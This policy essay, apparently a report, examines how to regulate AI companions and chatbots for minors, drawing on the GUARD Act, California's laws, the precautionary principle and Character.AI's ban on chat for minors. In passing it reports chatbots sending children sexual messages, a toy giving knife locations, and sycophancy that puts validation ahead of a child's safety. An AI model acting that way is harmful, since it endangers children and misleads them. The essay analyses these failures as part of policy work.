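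Homework help may create a weaker pressure to do what other children do. If most of a class uses a chatbot to improve their essays, a student who writes her own may get lower marks than her classmates. A school can reduce that pressure by giving more weight to unaided tests.

The source of the harm differs too. On social media, much of it comes from other users, such as bullies, drug dealers and adults looking for sex. An AI companion doesn't connect a child with any of them. When it sends a child sexual messages, the company's own software has written them, which makes it easier to hold the company responsible.

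Conversations with chatbots are also more private. A friend or relative may notice a worrying post on Instagram, but nobody else normally sees what a child writes to a companion. Even a private message on social media usually goes to another person, who could tell someone. This privacy is a reason to be more careful with companions than with public feeds. It also makes companions harder to study, because researchers can collect public posts without a company's help, but not private chats.

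A chatbot can tailor what it says to a child more closely than a social media feed can. If a girl watches dieting videos, a feed can show her more of other people's videos. A companion with persistent memory can bring up the weight she mentioned on Tuesday and write a reply just for her. That reply could praise her for skipping lunch or urge her to talk to a doctor. Tutoring chatbots depend on the same tailoring, so a law that banned it everywhere would remove much of their benefit.

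Chatbots' educational value is another reason not to copy social media policy directly. Haidt and Rausch argue that restricting social media would do little harm even if it proved a mistake, since children would only have to wait until 16 and could keep in touch in other ways. Waiting until 16 for a chatbot could deprive a pupil in Sierra Leone of a useful maths tutor. But their argument is about as strong for an app that offers only romantic characters as it is for Instagram.

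Companies also have more control over what a chatbot says. Instagram can only choose which of its users' posts to show, hide or remove, while a chatbot company can retrain its model, change its instructions or block a kind of reply for every user at once. This control is imperfect, because users find ways around safeguards and an update can bring back an old fault. Still, it makes feature bans more practical for chatbots than content rules are for social media, and it weakens the case for keeping children away from chatbots altogether.

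Restricting one company at a time may fail for both social media and chatbots. According to KIRO 7's *Meta settlement may fail to curb teen social media use* (2026), new research suggests that Meta's limits will probably not reduce teenagers' overall use unless other platforms adopt similar ones. The settlement accounts for this by lowering Meta's daily limit to one hour if TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent terms, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Teenagers can switch chatbots even more easily than social media platforms, because they don't have to persuade their friends to move with them.

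### California's law on addictive features

California's legislature responded to the evidence on social media with AB 1709, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. The law requires social media companies either to stop offering "addictive" tools to users under 16 or to keep those users off their platforms. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, gives infinite scroll and autoplay as examples. *Assembly Third Reading* (2026), the California Assembly's analysis of an April version of the bill, defined an addictive feature as a "psychologically exploitative" one that is intended to maximise engagement and foreseeably leads to compulsive use. That version also listed notifications and addictive feeds as possible examples.

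The bill began as a complete ban on social media for children. EPIC (2026) worked with legislators to amend it so that young people could still socialize online. The Senate passed the amended bill 39 to 0, according to Common Sense Media (2026), which co-sponsored it.

A 15-year-old can keep her Instagram account if the company gives her a version without these features, perhaps one that shows her friends' posts in order and then stops. If the company decides that such a version isn't worth building, she loses the account until she turns 16. EFF, a digital rights group, therefore still calls the law a ban. Its objection seems stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, because little would be left of TikTok without a personalised, endless feed. The law is stricter than the Meta settlement in one respect, since the settlement did not restrict infinite scroll.

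Newsom signed Adam's Law the same day, and it too lets minors keep using chatbots under limits. Anyone who cites social media as a reason to bar minors from all chatbots therefore has to explain why chatbots should face stricter limits than California placed on social media after two decades of experience.

Supporters of a ban on companions can answer that the relationship itself is the addictive feature. Instagram without infinite scroll would still let people see friends' photographs, but a companion without affection and shared history may no longer be a companion. That answer has some force for an app that sells virtual girlfriends, but very little for a chatbot that explains chemistry.

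### What the precedent supports if the average harm was small

Even if the sceptics are right that social media made the average teenager only very slightly worse off, governments still spent years unable to tell, while the companies held data that could have helped. The strongest lesson for chatbots is therefore to give independent researchers early access to data. Murthy asked for something similar in 2023, when up to 95% of American teenagers already used social media.

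With that access, researchers could run experiments that they cannot run from outside. A company might turn off persistent memory for a random half of the 16-year-olds who agreed to take part with their parents' consent. After a year, researchers could compare how the two groups get on with their friends, without reading anyone's conversations. To study how a chatbot handles a crisis, researchers would need to read the conversations, so the users would need stronger protection.

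The Meta settlement offers a model for chatbot laws. It creates a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online, according to Scientific American, and gives an independent auditor access to the company's raw data. Its one serious flaw is that the states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, according to Bansal and Hendrix, so parents and most scientists may never see them. A chatbot law could require companies to publish the findings with users' details removed.

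Researchers also need to study children who don't use chatbots while there are still enough of them to form a comparison group. About a third of American teenagers told Pew in 2025 that they did not use chatbots. If that share falls as low as it has for social media, the remaining non-users may be too few and too unusual to compare with everyone else. The new state laws on AI companions could help. Most take effect in 2027, so children in some states will get protections that children elsewhere lack, much as some colleges got Facebook before others. Economists had to use old surveys to compare those colleges, but states could start measuring children's friendships and mental health before the companion laws take effect.

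The last missing safeguard was a rule for stopping the experiment. For AI companions, a regulator could announce that it will tighten limits if heavy users fall behind similar teenagers by a stated amount after two years. It could also commit to loosening limits that make no difference.

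## Restricting first and studying later: the precautionary argument

A regulator who plans to review the rules after two years of research still has to decide what children may do in the meantime. Many campaigners want children to stay off AI companions, or off chatbots at school, until researchers know more. These campaigners often appeal to the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law that has a weak and a strong form.

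### Weak and strong precaution

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The declaration concerns the environment, but if the same rule applied to chatbots, legislators couldn't justify delay just because proof was lacking. They still wouldn't have to adopt a measure unless it was cost-effective.

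The strong version puts the burden of proof on the product's maker. The Wingspread statement, which a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, assigns it to "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public". Under this rule, a 14-year-old could not use a companion until its maker had shown it was safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that everything then depends on what the company has to show.

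Sunstein also reports four versions that another legal scholar, Richard Stewart, distinguished. The examples in the last column apply them to companions.

| Stewart's version | What it requires | What it might mean for companions |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about harm does not rule out regulation | A legislature may act before long studies finish |
| Margin of safety | Limits below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | If harm appeared only above two hours a day, a limit of one hour |
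| Best available technology | The best existing safeguards, unless the product poses no appreciable risk | The most reliable system for detecting a crisis |
| Prohibitory | A prohibition, unless the product poses no appreciable risk | No companions for minors until companies show this |

Only the prohibitory version keeps minors off companions altogether, so a legislator can believe in precaution and still oppose a ban.

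### Who wants a pause and who opposes one

Several groups argue for something close to the prohibitory version. In *OpenAI, xAI, and MetaAI Must Restrict Minors from AI Chatbots*, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE) would restrict minors' use of chatbots in general until companies prove them safe. Gaia Bernstein (2026), in *From Bans to Recalls*, asks for proof before launch that a companion keeps within guardrails, does not foster excessive use and does not displace human relationships. For companions already on the market, Bernstein treats proposed bans for minors as recalls. On this view, a companion could return once its maker had fixed the fault, as a recalled car model can.

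Others want to keep minors off companions without making the restriction temporary. According to Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* (2025), a coalition including Jonathan Haidt's organisation and American Compass recommended that minors not use humanlike companions at all. An opinion article in Psychiatric Times (2025) called for a ban on companion products for under-18s. Common Sense Media's 2025 risk assessment, quoted by The Markup (2025), put more weight on what is still unknown, warning of long-term risks that "we simply haven't had enough time to understand yet".

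The largest campaign for a pause concerns schools. In April 2026, Fairplay's *Coalition of Organizations and Experts Calls for Pause on Generative AI* (2026) asked for a five-year pause on all student-facing generative AI from preschool through high school, and invoked the precautionary principle by name. Fortune (2026) counts more than 250 experts and organisations in the coalition and reports that they want a permanent ban on any product that fails safety tests during the pause. A Canadian petition, *Pause on Generative AI in BC Schools*, asks for a two-year pause that would also cover homework. Brookings has published a milder case for slowing down; it sees benefits in "narrow" tools built on vetted material and significant risks in extensive use of general-purpose chatbots.

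The Fairplay coalition overstates the evidence in part of its case. It claims in its statement that pupils who study with chatbots do worse on tests even when the chatbot withholds answers. In the Turkish experiment, pupils whose chatbot gave hints did about as well as those who had no chatbot.

In September 2026, New York City's school district blocked AI for about 600,000 pupils up to 8th grade, and Los Angeles's stopped its use on school devices for a year, according to Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026). Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, told Axios that sweeping bans could take away tools that help pupils with special needs and those learning English.

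California has adopted a moratorium on making or selling toys with a companion chatbot for children under 16 (CalMatters, *SB 867*, 2026). The law expires on January 1, 2031. The children's organisation Children Now sponsored it, and the California Legislature lists the state's retailers' association among its opponents.

In *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, Sameer Hinduja (2026) argues that such a ban treats careful and careless companies alike and leaves researchers knowing no more in 2031 than they do now. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report from the technology think tank ITIF, Alex Ambrose (2026) opposes banning chatbots for all minors and prefers parental controls, targeted safeguards and more research funding.

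### The objection that precaution forbids everything

Sunstein accepts the weak principle but thinks the strong one "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk, so a rule against taking unproven risks forbids them all. Neither a company that offers children a companion nor a legislature that closes their accounts can prove that its decision will never harm a child. Bernstein cites a study in which 3% of participants said the companion app Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Those reports don't show what would have happened without the app, but a legislature that had to rule out harm before acting could not ignore them.

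Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle neither demands the removal of all risk nor ignores trade-offs. It is meant to make companies research the dangers of their products before anyone gets hurt. This is a good answer where a company can realistically produce proof of safety. The principle also avoids paralysis by holding new products back by default. Supporters of that default can point out that children managed without AI companions until a few years ago. Sunstein would probably object that it assumes the existing situation is safe, and plenty of teenagers were lonely before AI companions existed.

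Another reply is to apply the principle only to serious or irreversible harm, as the Rio Declaration does. The principle then gives some guidance, because it covers permanent damage to a child's social skills but not the loss of an enjoyable pastime. It would support keeping romantic companions from 12-year-olds, if it is plausible enough that the companions replace practice with people. It gives no answer for Leila, the 17-year-old with the violent stepfather, since either restricting or allowing her access could do her serious harm.

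Sunstein suggests a more graded approach, in which weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public about the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. By that standard, governments have enough evidence to stop chatbots sending children sexual messages. The evidence on children's development would justify research, disclosure and perhaps limits that take little away from children, but not yet a long ban on every companion.

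People may also misjudge the risks. Sunstein argues that they focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and the deaths of three named teenagers come to mind more easily than the unknown number whom a chatbot has calmed down. But the same bias could also lead the public to underrate a slow loss of social skill, because it gets no news coverage.

### What earlier technology panics suggest

Ambrose warns legislators against a moral panic about AI, and there have been similar panics before. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, finds the same widespread concern about novels, radio and smartphones. Each time, psychologists study the new technology to reassure a worried public, but they have no theory that carries over from the last one, so they more or less start again. According to Orben, the evidence doesn't settle the worry, and people eventually start worrying about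 something newer.

Past false alarms are a reason to be a little more sceptical of the next one. But a panic that faded before the question was answered doesn't prove that the technology was harmless. Orben complains that starting the research again with each new technology delays policies that are needed. That criticism applies to waiting for research as much as to panic. Governments have also reacted too late to real dangers, and Sunstein cites a collection of such cases that includes asbestos.

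For chatbots, this suggests studying features that will outlast today's products, such as persistent memory or flattery. A trial of either would still be useful after children had moved on to another app.

### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a state is deciding whether to keep AI companions from minors for five years, after which it will decide again for another five. There is a 10% chance that companions do serious harm. Five years of open access will lower the total well-being of the state's children by 60 points if they do, and raise it by 10 points if they don't.

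Waiting avoids an expected harm of 6 points (a 10% chance of 60) and gives up an expected benefit of 9 points (a 90% chance of 10). On these numbers, the state should allow companions, for an expected net gain of 3 points.

Now suppose the harm is irreversible because children who miss years of practice with people never catch up, and it rises to 150 points. Waiting avoids 15 points of expected harm and gives up 9 points of expected benefit, so the state should restrict access. Waiting is now worthwhile if the probability of serious harm is above about 6%, down from about 14%, but nobody currently knows whether the real probability is nearer 5% or 15%. The losses from a ban may be lasting too. If some isolated teenagers never recovered from losing their companions, so that access was worth 20 points, waiting would give up 18 points and the state should allow companions.

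Learning improves the expected result in the second five years. If the state knows by then whether companions are harmful, it can ban or allow them accordingly, for an expected gain of 9 points. If it knows no more than before, it can only choose the policy with the better expected result, which is worth 3 points if the harm would be reversible and nothing if it would be lasting. The table gives expected totals for the ten years, with the benefit of access again set at 10 points.

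| Policy for the first five years | Reversible harm (60 points) | Lasting harm (150 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Allow, and learn nothing | 6 | −6 |
| Allow, and learn the answer | 12 | 3 |
| Restrict, and learn nothing | 3 | 0 |
| Restrict, and learn the answer | 9 | 9 |

Even if the harm would be lasting, allowing companions and learning from the results is better than a ban from which nobody learns anything (3 points against 0). A ban that people learn from is also better than open access that they don't, even if the harm would be reversible (9 against 6). Anyone arguing for or against restricting first therefore needs to explain where the knowledge will come from.

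When the harm may be lasting, the state does best to restrict companions for most children and study their use in a few. If 2% of children used companions in a trial, the expected loss would be only 0.12 points, and the knowledge would be worth 9 points. This assumes, optimistically, that five years of research would reveal the answer.

### What "until the effects are understood" could mean

Some effects take only weeks to understand. Hinduja describes a teddy bear called Kumma that told testers from the consumer group PIRG where to find knives and matches and drifted into sexual conversation. After PIRG published its findings, the maker withdrew the bear, and OpenAI suspended the developer from using its model. When the bear went back on sale, it no longer had either fault. A pause that lasted until companies had found and fixed such faults could be short. However, the bear's guardrails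 had failed only in longer conversations, so quick tests would miss some faults.

A study of whether a year with a companion makes teenagers lonelier would probably take about three years, including recruitment and analysis. Learning whether using companions at 12 makes people worse at relationships at 22 would take ten years, by which time nobody will be using the same companions. If every new model had to pass such a test, a pause intended to be temporary would become permanent.

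Research also cannot show that a product has no effect, only that any effect is probably smaller than some amount. The Fairplay coalition wants AI products to "demonstrate absolute safety" and would keep them out of schools until they do, even after the five years are over. Even school playgrounds, where children are sometimes hurt, do not meet that standard. A workable pause would specify an outcome, the largest acceptable effect on it and a date. It might end, for example, once trials had shown with 95% confidence that two years' use lowers the average quality of teenagers' friendships by less than 0.1 standard deviations. It would need a separate condition for lonely or depressed teenagers, because the average could hide harm to them.

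### How many children a study needs

A small effect is hard to distinguish from chance, so researchers calculate beforehand how many people they need. For a simple trial with two equal groups, the usual formula is:

children per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the difference between the groups, in standard deviations, that the trial should be able to detect. The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². By convention, a result counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, which limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real effect. A standard error measures how much a result would vary by chance if researchers repeated the trial. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if there is one. The 2 is there because chance affects both groups.

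| What the trial should detect | Children per group |
|---|---|
| A difference of 0.2 SD | About 390 |
| A difference of 0.1 SD | About 1,570 |
| A difference of 0.05 SD | About 6,280 |
| A doubling of an event that strikes 10 in 100,000 a year | About 235,000, followed for a year |

A study needs four times as many children to detect an effect half as large. Small average effects still matter, because an average loss of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that one child in twenty loses a full standard deviation and the rest lose nothing.

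Real trials need more children than the formula gives. If almost 63% dropped out, as in the year-long study of Character.AI users, researchers would have to recruit about 4,240 children per group to finish with 1,570. If only half of the children offered a companion used it, the average effect would halve, and researchers would need four times as many children. The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT had 981 participants in all.

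The last row uses a different formula because a rare event, such as a suicide attempt that needs intensive care, either happens to a child or doesn't. With 235,000 children in each group, researchers would expect about 24 such events in one group and 47 in the other. With 10,000 in each, they would expect one and two, and could learn almost nothing from the difference. A trial of 470,000 children would be about thirteen times the size of the largest social media trial.

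A case-control study can investigate rare events with far fewer people. Researchers start with teenagers who have had a severe crisis and compare their earlier chatbot use with that of similar teenagers who haven't. If 30% of the comparison group used companions, about 140 teenagers in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of the risk. But unhappy teenagers seek out chatbots, so researchers would need records of how each teenager was doing before they started using one.

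### Studying a product that children may not use

A complete ban makes later study harder because it removes the users researchers would learn from. Children who evade the ban are a poor substitute, since they may differ from other children in many ways. Hinduja makes this objection to California's toy law. Researchers at Cambridge watched 14 young children play with an AI toy. When a 3-year-old told it "I'm sad", the toy misheard and replied that it was a happy little bot. Researchers can spot a failure like that in an afternoon in a laboratory, but Hinduja points out that such a short session cannot show how a year of ordinary use affects a child.

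The objection is strong, but it probably goes too far for a ban in one state. The toys remain on sale elsewhere, so researchers can study families in Nevada. California's law covers making, selling and exchanging the toys but doesn't mention lending them, so a university might still be able to lend families toys from another state. The pause also has a different stated purpose. According to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, it is meant to give lawmakers time to update safety rules, and they can write many of those without a long trial. But the law doesn't require anyone to do research, and it gives toy companies little reason to pay for any. A national ban on all companions would leave researchers far fewer places to study them.

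One option is a trial of delayed access. Researchers would recruit 16-year-olds who wanted a companion and whose parents agreed, then let a randomly chosen half start immediately and the rest a year later. If access were open, the trial would expose only teenagers who were going to use a companion anyway. Under a ban, it would need an exemption and a rule for stopping early if participants did badly. The comparison would last only until the second group started, and some of that group would probably use another chatbot in the meantime.

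A government could also allow access to companions by age, starting with 17-year-olds and lowering the limit every two years if the results were good. Teenagers just above and just below the limit are almost the same age but differ in access, so a sudden gap in loneliness between them would probably come from the companions. However, a good result at 17 is weak evidence about 12-year-olds, who may have the most to lose.

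New York City's school rules draw such a line between 8th and 9th grade. Starting high school also changes much else in a pupil's life, so researchers would have to check whether the gap in unaided test scores between the two grades differs from the gap before the rules took effect. Most pupils can still use a chatbot at home, so the comparison would measure the effect of the school rules rather than of chatbots.

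Comparing states with and without companion laws could cover far more children. Suppose loneliness among teenagers rises by 0.02 standard deviations in states that restrict companions and by 0.06 in states that don't. If loneliness had been changing at the same rate in both groups before the laws, the difference of 0.04 is an estimate of the laws' effect. The estimate would be rough, because twenty states are only twenty cases, however many children live in them. A good result also wouldn't show which measure worked, because the laws combine several and a state may ban phones in schools the same year.

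Companies' data would fill many of the gaps. Researchers could see how long a teenager used a companion instead of asking her to remember, and could compare users before and after an update changed one feature. These studies would be quick and cheap, but companies' records don't show how she gets on with her friends. Researchers would also have to survey her and get her consent to link her answers to the records.

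Researchers should pay particular attention to children who prefer chatbots to people, because a study of typical teenagers would include few of them. The psychologist Mitch Prinstein surveyed more than 2,000 American middle school pupils and found two to four such children in every classroom, according to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026).

### The comparison with medicines

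Bernstein would regulate companions somewhat like medicines, which companies must test in laboratories, in animals and in people before selling them. The rules for medicines restrict sales but allow supervised trials with volunteers. Neither California's toy law nor the Fairplay coalition's proposal provides for such trials. The coalition asks for audits, a register of products and a vetting process. These could detect dangerous replies, but not effects on learning or friendship that develop slowly.

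The history of medicines also shows a danger in protecting children by not studying them. For decades, researchers kept children out of most drug trials, so doctors had to guess at doses. Since 2003, US law has required companies to study many new drugs in children. Companies usually begin with adults and then move to younger groups. For example, American regulators cleared Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for people aged 16 and over in December 2020, for 12-to-15-year-olds in May 2021 and for 5-to-11-year-olds in October 2021.

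Companions would be harder to test in this way. A company may change its chatbot every few weeks, while a vaccine's formula stays the same. There is also no equivalent of a dummy injection, because a child will know whether she has a companion. Starting with adults would reveal less, since they already have the social skills at stake. Ethics committees might refuse to let researchers give a companion to a contented 12-year-old, who has little to gain from it, so trials would probably have to start with older teenagers who already use one or are lonely enough to benefit.

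Regulators approve medicines with serious side effects if the benefits are large enough. The comparison with medicines therefore supports requiring companies to produce evidence, but not requiring absolute safety.

### Laws that expire

An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a restriction, and affects who has a reason to pay for research. If a ban lapses automatically, as California's toy ban will in 2031, companies can wait for it to end. If it lasts until companies prove their products safe, they have a strong motive to run studies and to design them to find no harm. In that case, companies should pay for the research but have no say in who carries it out.

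Suppose a law bans AI companions for under-16s until January 2031, when the ban lapses unless legislators renew it. The law allows approved trials from the first day, funds them with a levy on companies and requires independent researchers to report by January 2030. If the trials were inconclusive, under-16s would get access by default, which seems right for a companion that helps shy teenagers rehearse conversations. For romantic companions aimed at 12-year-olds, where lasting harm is more plausible and the benefit smaller, the law could keep the ban until legislators voted to lift it.

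## Banning companions for everyone under 18

Some legislators want to go further than California's temporary moratorium on AI toys and permanently ban all AI companions for anyone under 18. The leading American proposal is the *GUARD Act* (2025), which Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in October 2025 with 19 cosponsors from both parties.

### What the GUARD Act would do

The bill would require companies to block minors from using any AI companion they offer to the public. Adults would have to prove their age before using one, for example with a government identity document or through a bank, phone or app-store account that already holds verified identification. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, and on that day companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its owner passed the age check.

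All chatbots, whatever the user's age, would also have to disclose at the start of each conversation that they are AI, and could not claim to be a therapist, doctor or other licensed professional. It would also become a crime to offer a chatbot to the public while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to commit suicide, injure themselves or attack others. Offenders would face a fine of up to $250,000 per offence, but no prison term. The US Attorney General could seek civil penalties of the same size from companies that broke the ban or skipped the age checks. State attorneys general could only ask a court to order a company to comply.

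The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on April 30, 2026, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from the senator's office. The tracking site Bill Sponsor shows that it went on the Senate calendar on May 11, and in December it still appears to be waiting for a vote. The House passed a rival child-safety package in late June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators called that package "toothless", and a Senate committee advanced four alternatives, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

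In November, senators were hoping to pass other child-safety measures as part of the annual defence bill. The measures described in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) do not include the GUARD Act. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Which chatbots the ban would cover

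The committee rewrote much of the bill before approving it. Civil liberties groups had complained that the original wording could stop children from getting homework help from chatbots, The Record reports. EFF accepts that the amended text addresses some of the broadest concerns, but still finds the definition of a companion unclear in borderline cases.

| | As introduced, October 2025 | As amended, May 2026 |
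|---|---|---|
| What counts as an AI companion | A chatbot with human-like replies whose design encourages simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | A chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction, and either shows lasting affection, responds to emotional disclosures or plays a lasting character |
| Who must prove their age | Users of almost any AI chatbot | Users of AI companions |
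| When a chatbot must disclose that it is an AI | At the start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | At the start of each conversation |
| Offence relating to self-harm and violence | Offering a chatbot that encourages these in anyone | Offering one that solicits, induces or coerces minors |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The original definition depended on what a company had designed its chatbot to do, while the amended one depends more on how the chatbot behaves. The amended definition probably covers ChatGPT as Adam Raine used it, since he confided in it over several months. Both definitions would cover a pirate captain on Character.AI that remembers last week's voyage, and Ella's stuffed rabbit, which plays a lasting character and tells her it misses her.

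Under a definition based on behaviour, the ban can apply to the same product at some times and not at others. ChatGPT could be lawful for a 16-year-old while he revises chemistry and an illegal companion an hour later, when he tells it about his parents' divorce. Arjun Sharda, who kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK before a test, might be a borderline case. The bill refers to "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction". A single comforting exchange might make ChatGPT a companion if "sustained" applies only to the relationship, but a few reassuring replies probably would not if it also applies to the interaction.

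With fines this large, a company is unlikely to rely on the more lenient reading. It could check every user's age, or make its chatbot change the subject whenever an unverified user sounds upset. A tutoring chatbot with a name, a personality and a memory of the pupil's progress could raise the same problem. EFF also worries about customer-service bots that sympathize with frustrated customers, but these seem less likely to be affected because the bill excludes chatbots that give only contextual replies and cannot discuss anything outside a narrow purpose.

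Congress could narrow the definition again, but companies could then avoid it more easily. A definition that covered only apps sold as companions would still let minors use chatbots for homework, but it wouldn't cover cases like that of Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot.

### California's near-ban

California came close to a ban in 2025 by a different route. The California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), an analysis of a bill by Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan, explains that the bill would have let companies offer companions to minors only if the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain behaviours. These included encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, offering therapy without professional supervision, and having sexual conversations. They also included excessive sycophancy, which the bill described as putting validation of a child's beliefs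 or wishes ahead of accuracy or safety.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, writing that its restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. He also argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and question its answers, and that they cannot do so if the state keeps it from them. He had just signed a milder law requiring crisis protocols and reminders to take breaks. He promised to work on another bill, and Adam's Law followed in 2026.

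Newsom's reading of AB 1064 is plausible because a language model can produce an almost unlimited range of replies. A company can make harmful replies rare, but it would struggle to show that they are unforeseeable. The industry coalition that opposed the bill gave the example of weight-loss tips, which help most people but might encourage a girl's undisclosed eating disorder. It also asked how a chatbot should answer a seven-year-old's question about Santa. Of the behaviors the bill listed, sycophancy was probably the hardest to rule out.

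His argument about education is weaker for companions, because a student can learn to check a chatbot's claims while writing a history essay, without using a companion. But AB 1064 also covered general-purpose chatbots if they remembered users, asked unprompted questions about their feelings and kept up a conversation about their lives. Companies could have responded by shutting minors out entirely, though they might have just removed those features for them. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in 2027, uses a similar test of foreseeable harm and may show which option companies choose.

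Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blames the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign. Other states have not enacted a complete ban either. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, a tracker of state bills up to May 20, 2026, lists only one that would have kept minors off chatbots altogether, a Minnesota bill that failed.

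New York's 2026 budget bill includes a narrower provision on companions for minors on social media. The state Senate passed the bill on May 26, according to Bill Sponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 10008*. A restriction of that scope could cover a companion built into Instagram but would not cover separate apps. Another state Senate bill would prohibit unsafe features rather than companions themselves.

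### What happened when Character.AI ended chat for minors

The nearest thing to a test of a ban came from a company, Character.AI. The day after Hawley introduced his bill, it announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). It limited minors' daily chat time for a few weeks, then began closing the feature to them in late November 2025.

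Minors can still use the site to create videos, stories and streams with characters, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes the main replacement for chat as a visual story in which users choose how the plot develops. Minors can no longer talk to a character about their day.

*After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that Character.AI had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom said they were under 18. That would be fewer than 2 million minors, but the real number was probably higher, because children could give a false age. Harrison Dupré reports in *Character.AI Users in Full Meltdown After Minors Banned From Chats* that the company had consistently refused to share data on users' ages with journalists.

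Many young users were upset. WDEF's *Character.AI Bans Users Under 18, Sparking Teen Grief Over Lost AI Relationships* quotes Olga Lopez, who was 13: "I'm losing the memories I had with these bots." Another teenager said they had cried for days. Some blamed the developers or worried parents, and one blamed other teenagers for not using the bots "normally".

Other minors welcomed the decision. One called the app "a drug" on Reddit's Character.AI forum and said it was better to have it taken away because they had tried to quit and failed. Another said they spent 13 hours a day on it and had lost social skills, but also that it "kinda keeps me alive". These few posts come from a forum that probably attracts the keenest users, so they cannot show which reaction was more common. But they complicate the objection that a ban overrides what teenagers want, because some had already tried to stop.

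Nobody appears to have published figures on where the young users went. Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said the company had already lost much of its under-18 user base because of earlier safety features, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*. He expected to lose more but could not predict how many would switch to the new features. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found users discussing moves to other platforms and sharing tools to help with the move, though it did not single out minors. Some young users may have stayed despite the ban. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that it was easy to sign up with a false age and that, anecdotally, young people still got in.

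A restriction by one company is also weak evidence of how a national law would work, since users could quickly switch to a rival. It does show that a company can stop offering minors these conversations and still offer them something else.

### The case for a clear line

Common Sense Media concludes in its review of Character.AI that social AI companions pose "unacceptable risks" and that nobody under 18 should use them. The GUARD Act's sponsors argue in the bill's findings that companions can exploit minors' "developmental vulnerabilities" and expose them to grooming, addiction and self-harm. The evidence for addiction is weaker than the evidence for grooming or self-harm.

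A ban is easy to explain. A grandmother who has never opened a companion app can understand that it is for adults, but she would have trouble checking whether its memory settings suited a 14-year-old. A ban also avoids relying on filters that may work in a short test and fail after weeks of conversation, but it still relies on companies to check ages properly and to admit that their product is a companion.

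A ban would make it easier for parents to refuse to let their children use companions. A father could point to the law instead of repeatedly defending his decision, and his daughter would be less likely to have friends who were allowed to use one. This benefit is smaller than it would be for a social media ban.

The commercial argument for a ban is stronger. If the law only limits features, a company may still earn more from a 15-year-old who stays longer, so it has a reason to look for the most engaging design the rules allow. A ban removes any lawful reason to attract her. Character.AI's subscriptions start at about $8 a month, and at that price a single maximum fine under the GUARD Act would equal a year's payments from about 2,600 subscribers. A company could still earn money from children who lied about their age, but only if it was willing to risk the penalty.

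A national ban would also keep companies from losing customers to less careful rivals. Coinlive's *Character.AI Faces User Backlash After Viral Deletion Prompt Sparks Mass Departures* reports that Anand supports Hawley's proposal. He may well believe that a ban would protect children, but it would also hold his competitors to a restriction his company has already accepted.

Setting the limit at 18 is harder to justify than having a limit. Icenogle and colleagues suggested 18 or later for decisions made under strong emotion, a description that fits a late-night conversation with a companion. But their results varied a great deal between people of the same age. In *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions*, ITIF objects that the bill treats a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old alike, and that even two 16-year-olds can differ in maturity. A limit of 16 would still protect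 the younger adolescents who likely have the most social learning ahead of them.

### Teenagers who rely on a companion

The most serious objection is that a ban would take support away from isolated teenagers. EFF imagines a family that uses a chatbot to help a lonely teenager practise talking to people. WDEF quoted a teenager who used Character.AI for comfort "when I can't talk to my friends or therapist". Such accounts don't show that the app improved anyone's life over time, but short sessions with AI companions have relieved loneliness in experiments.

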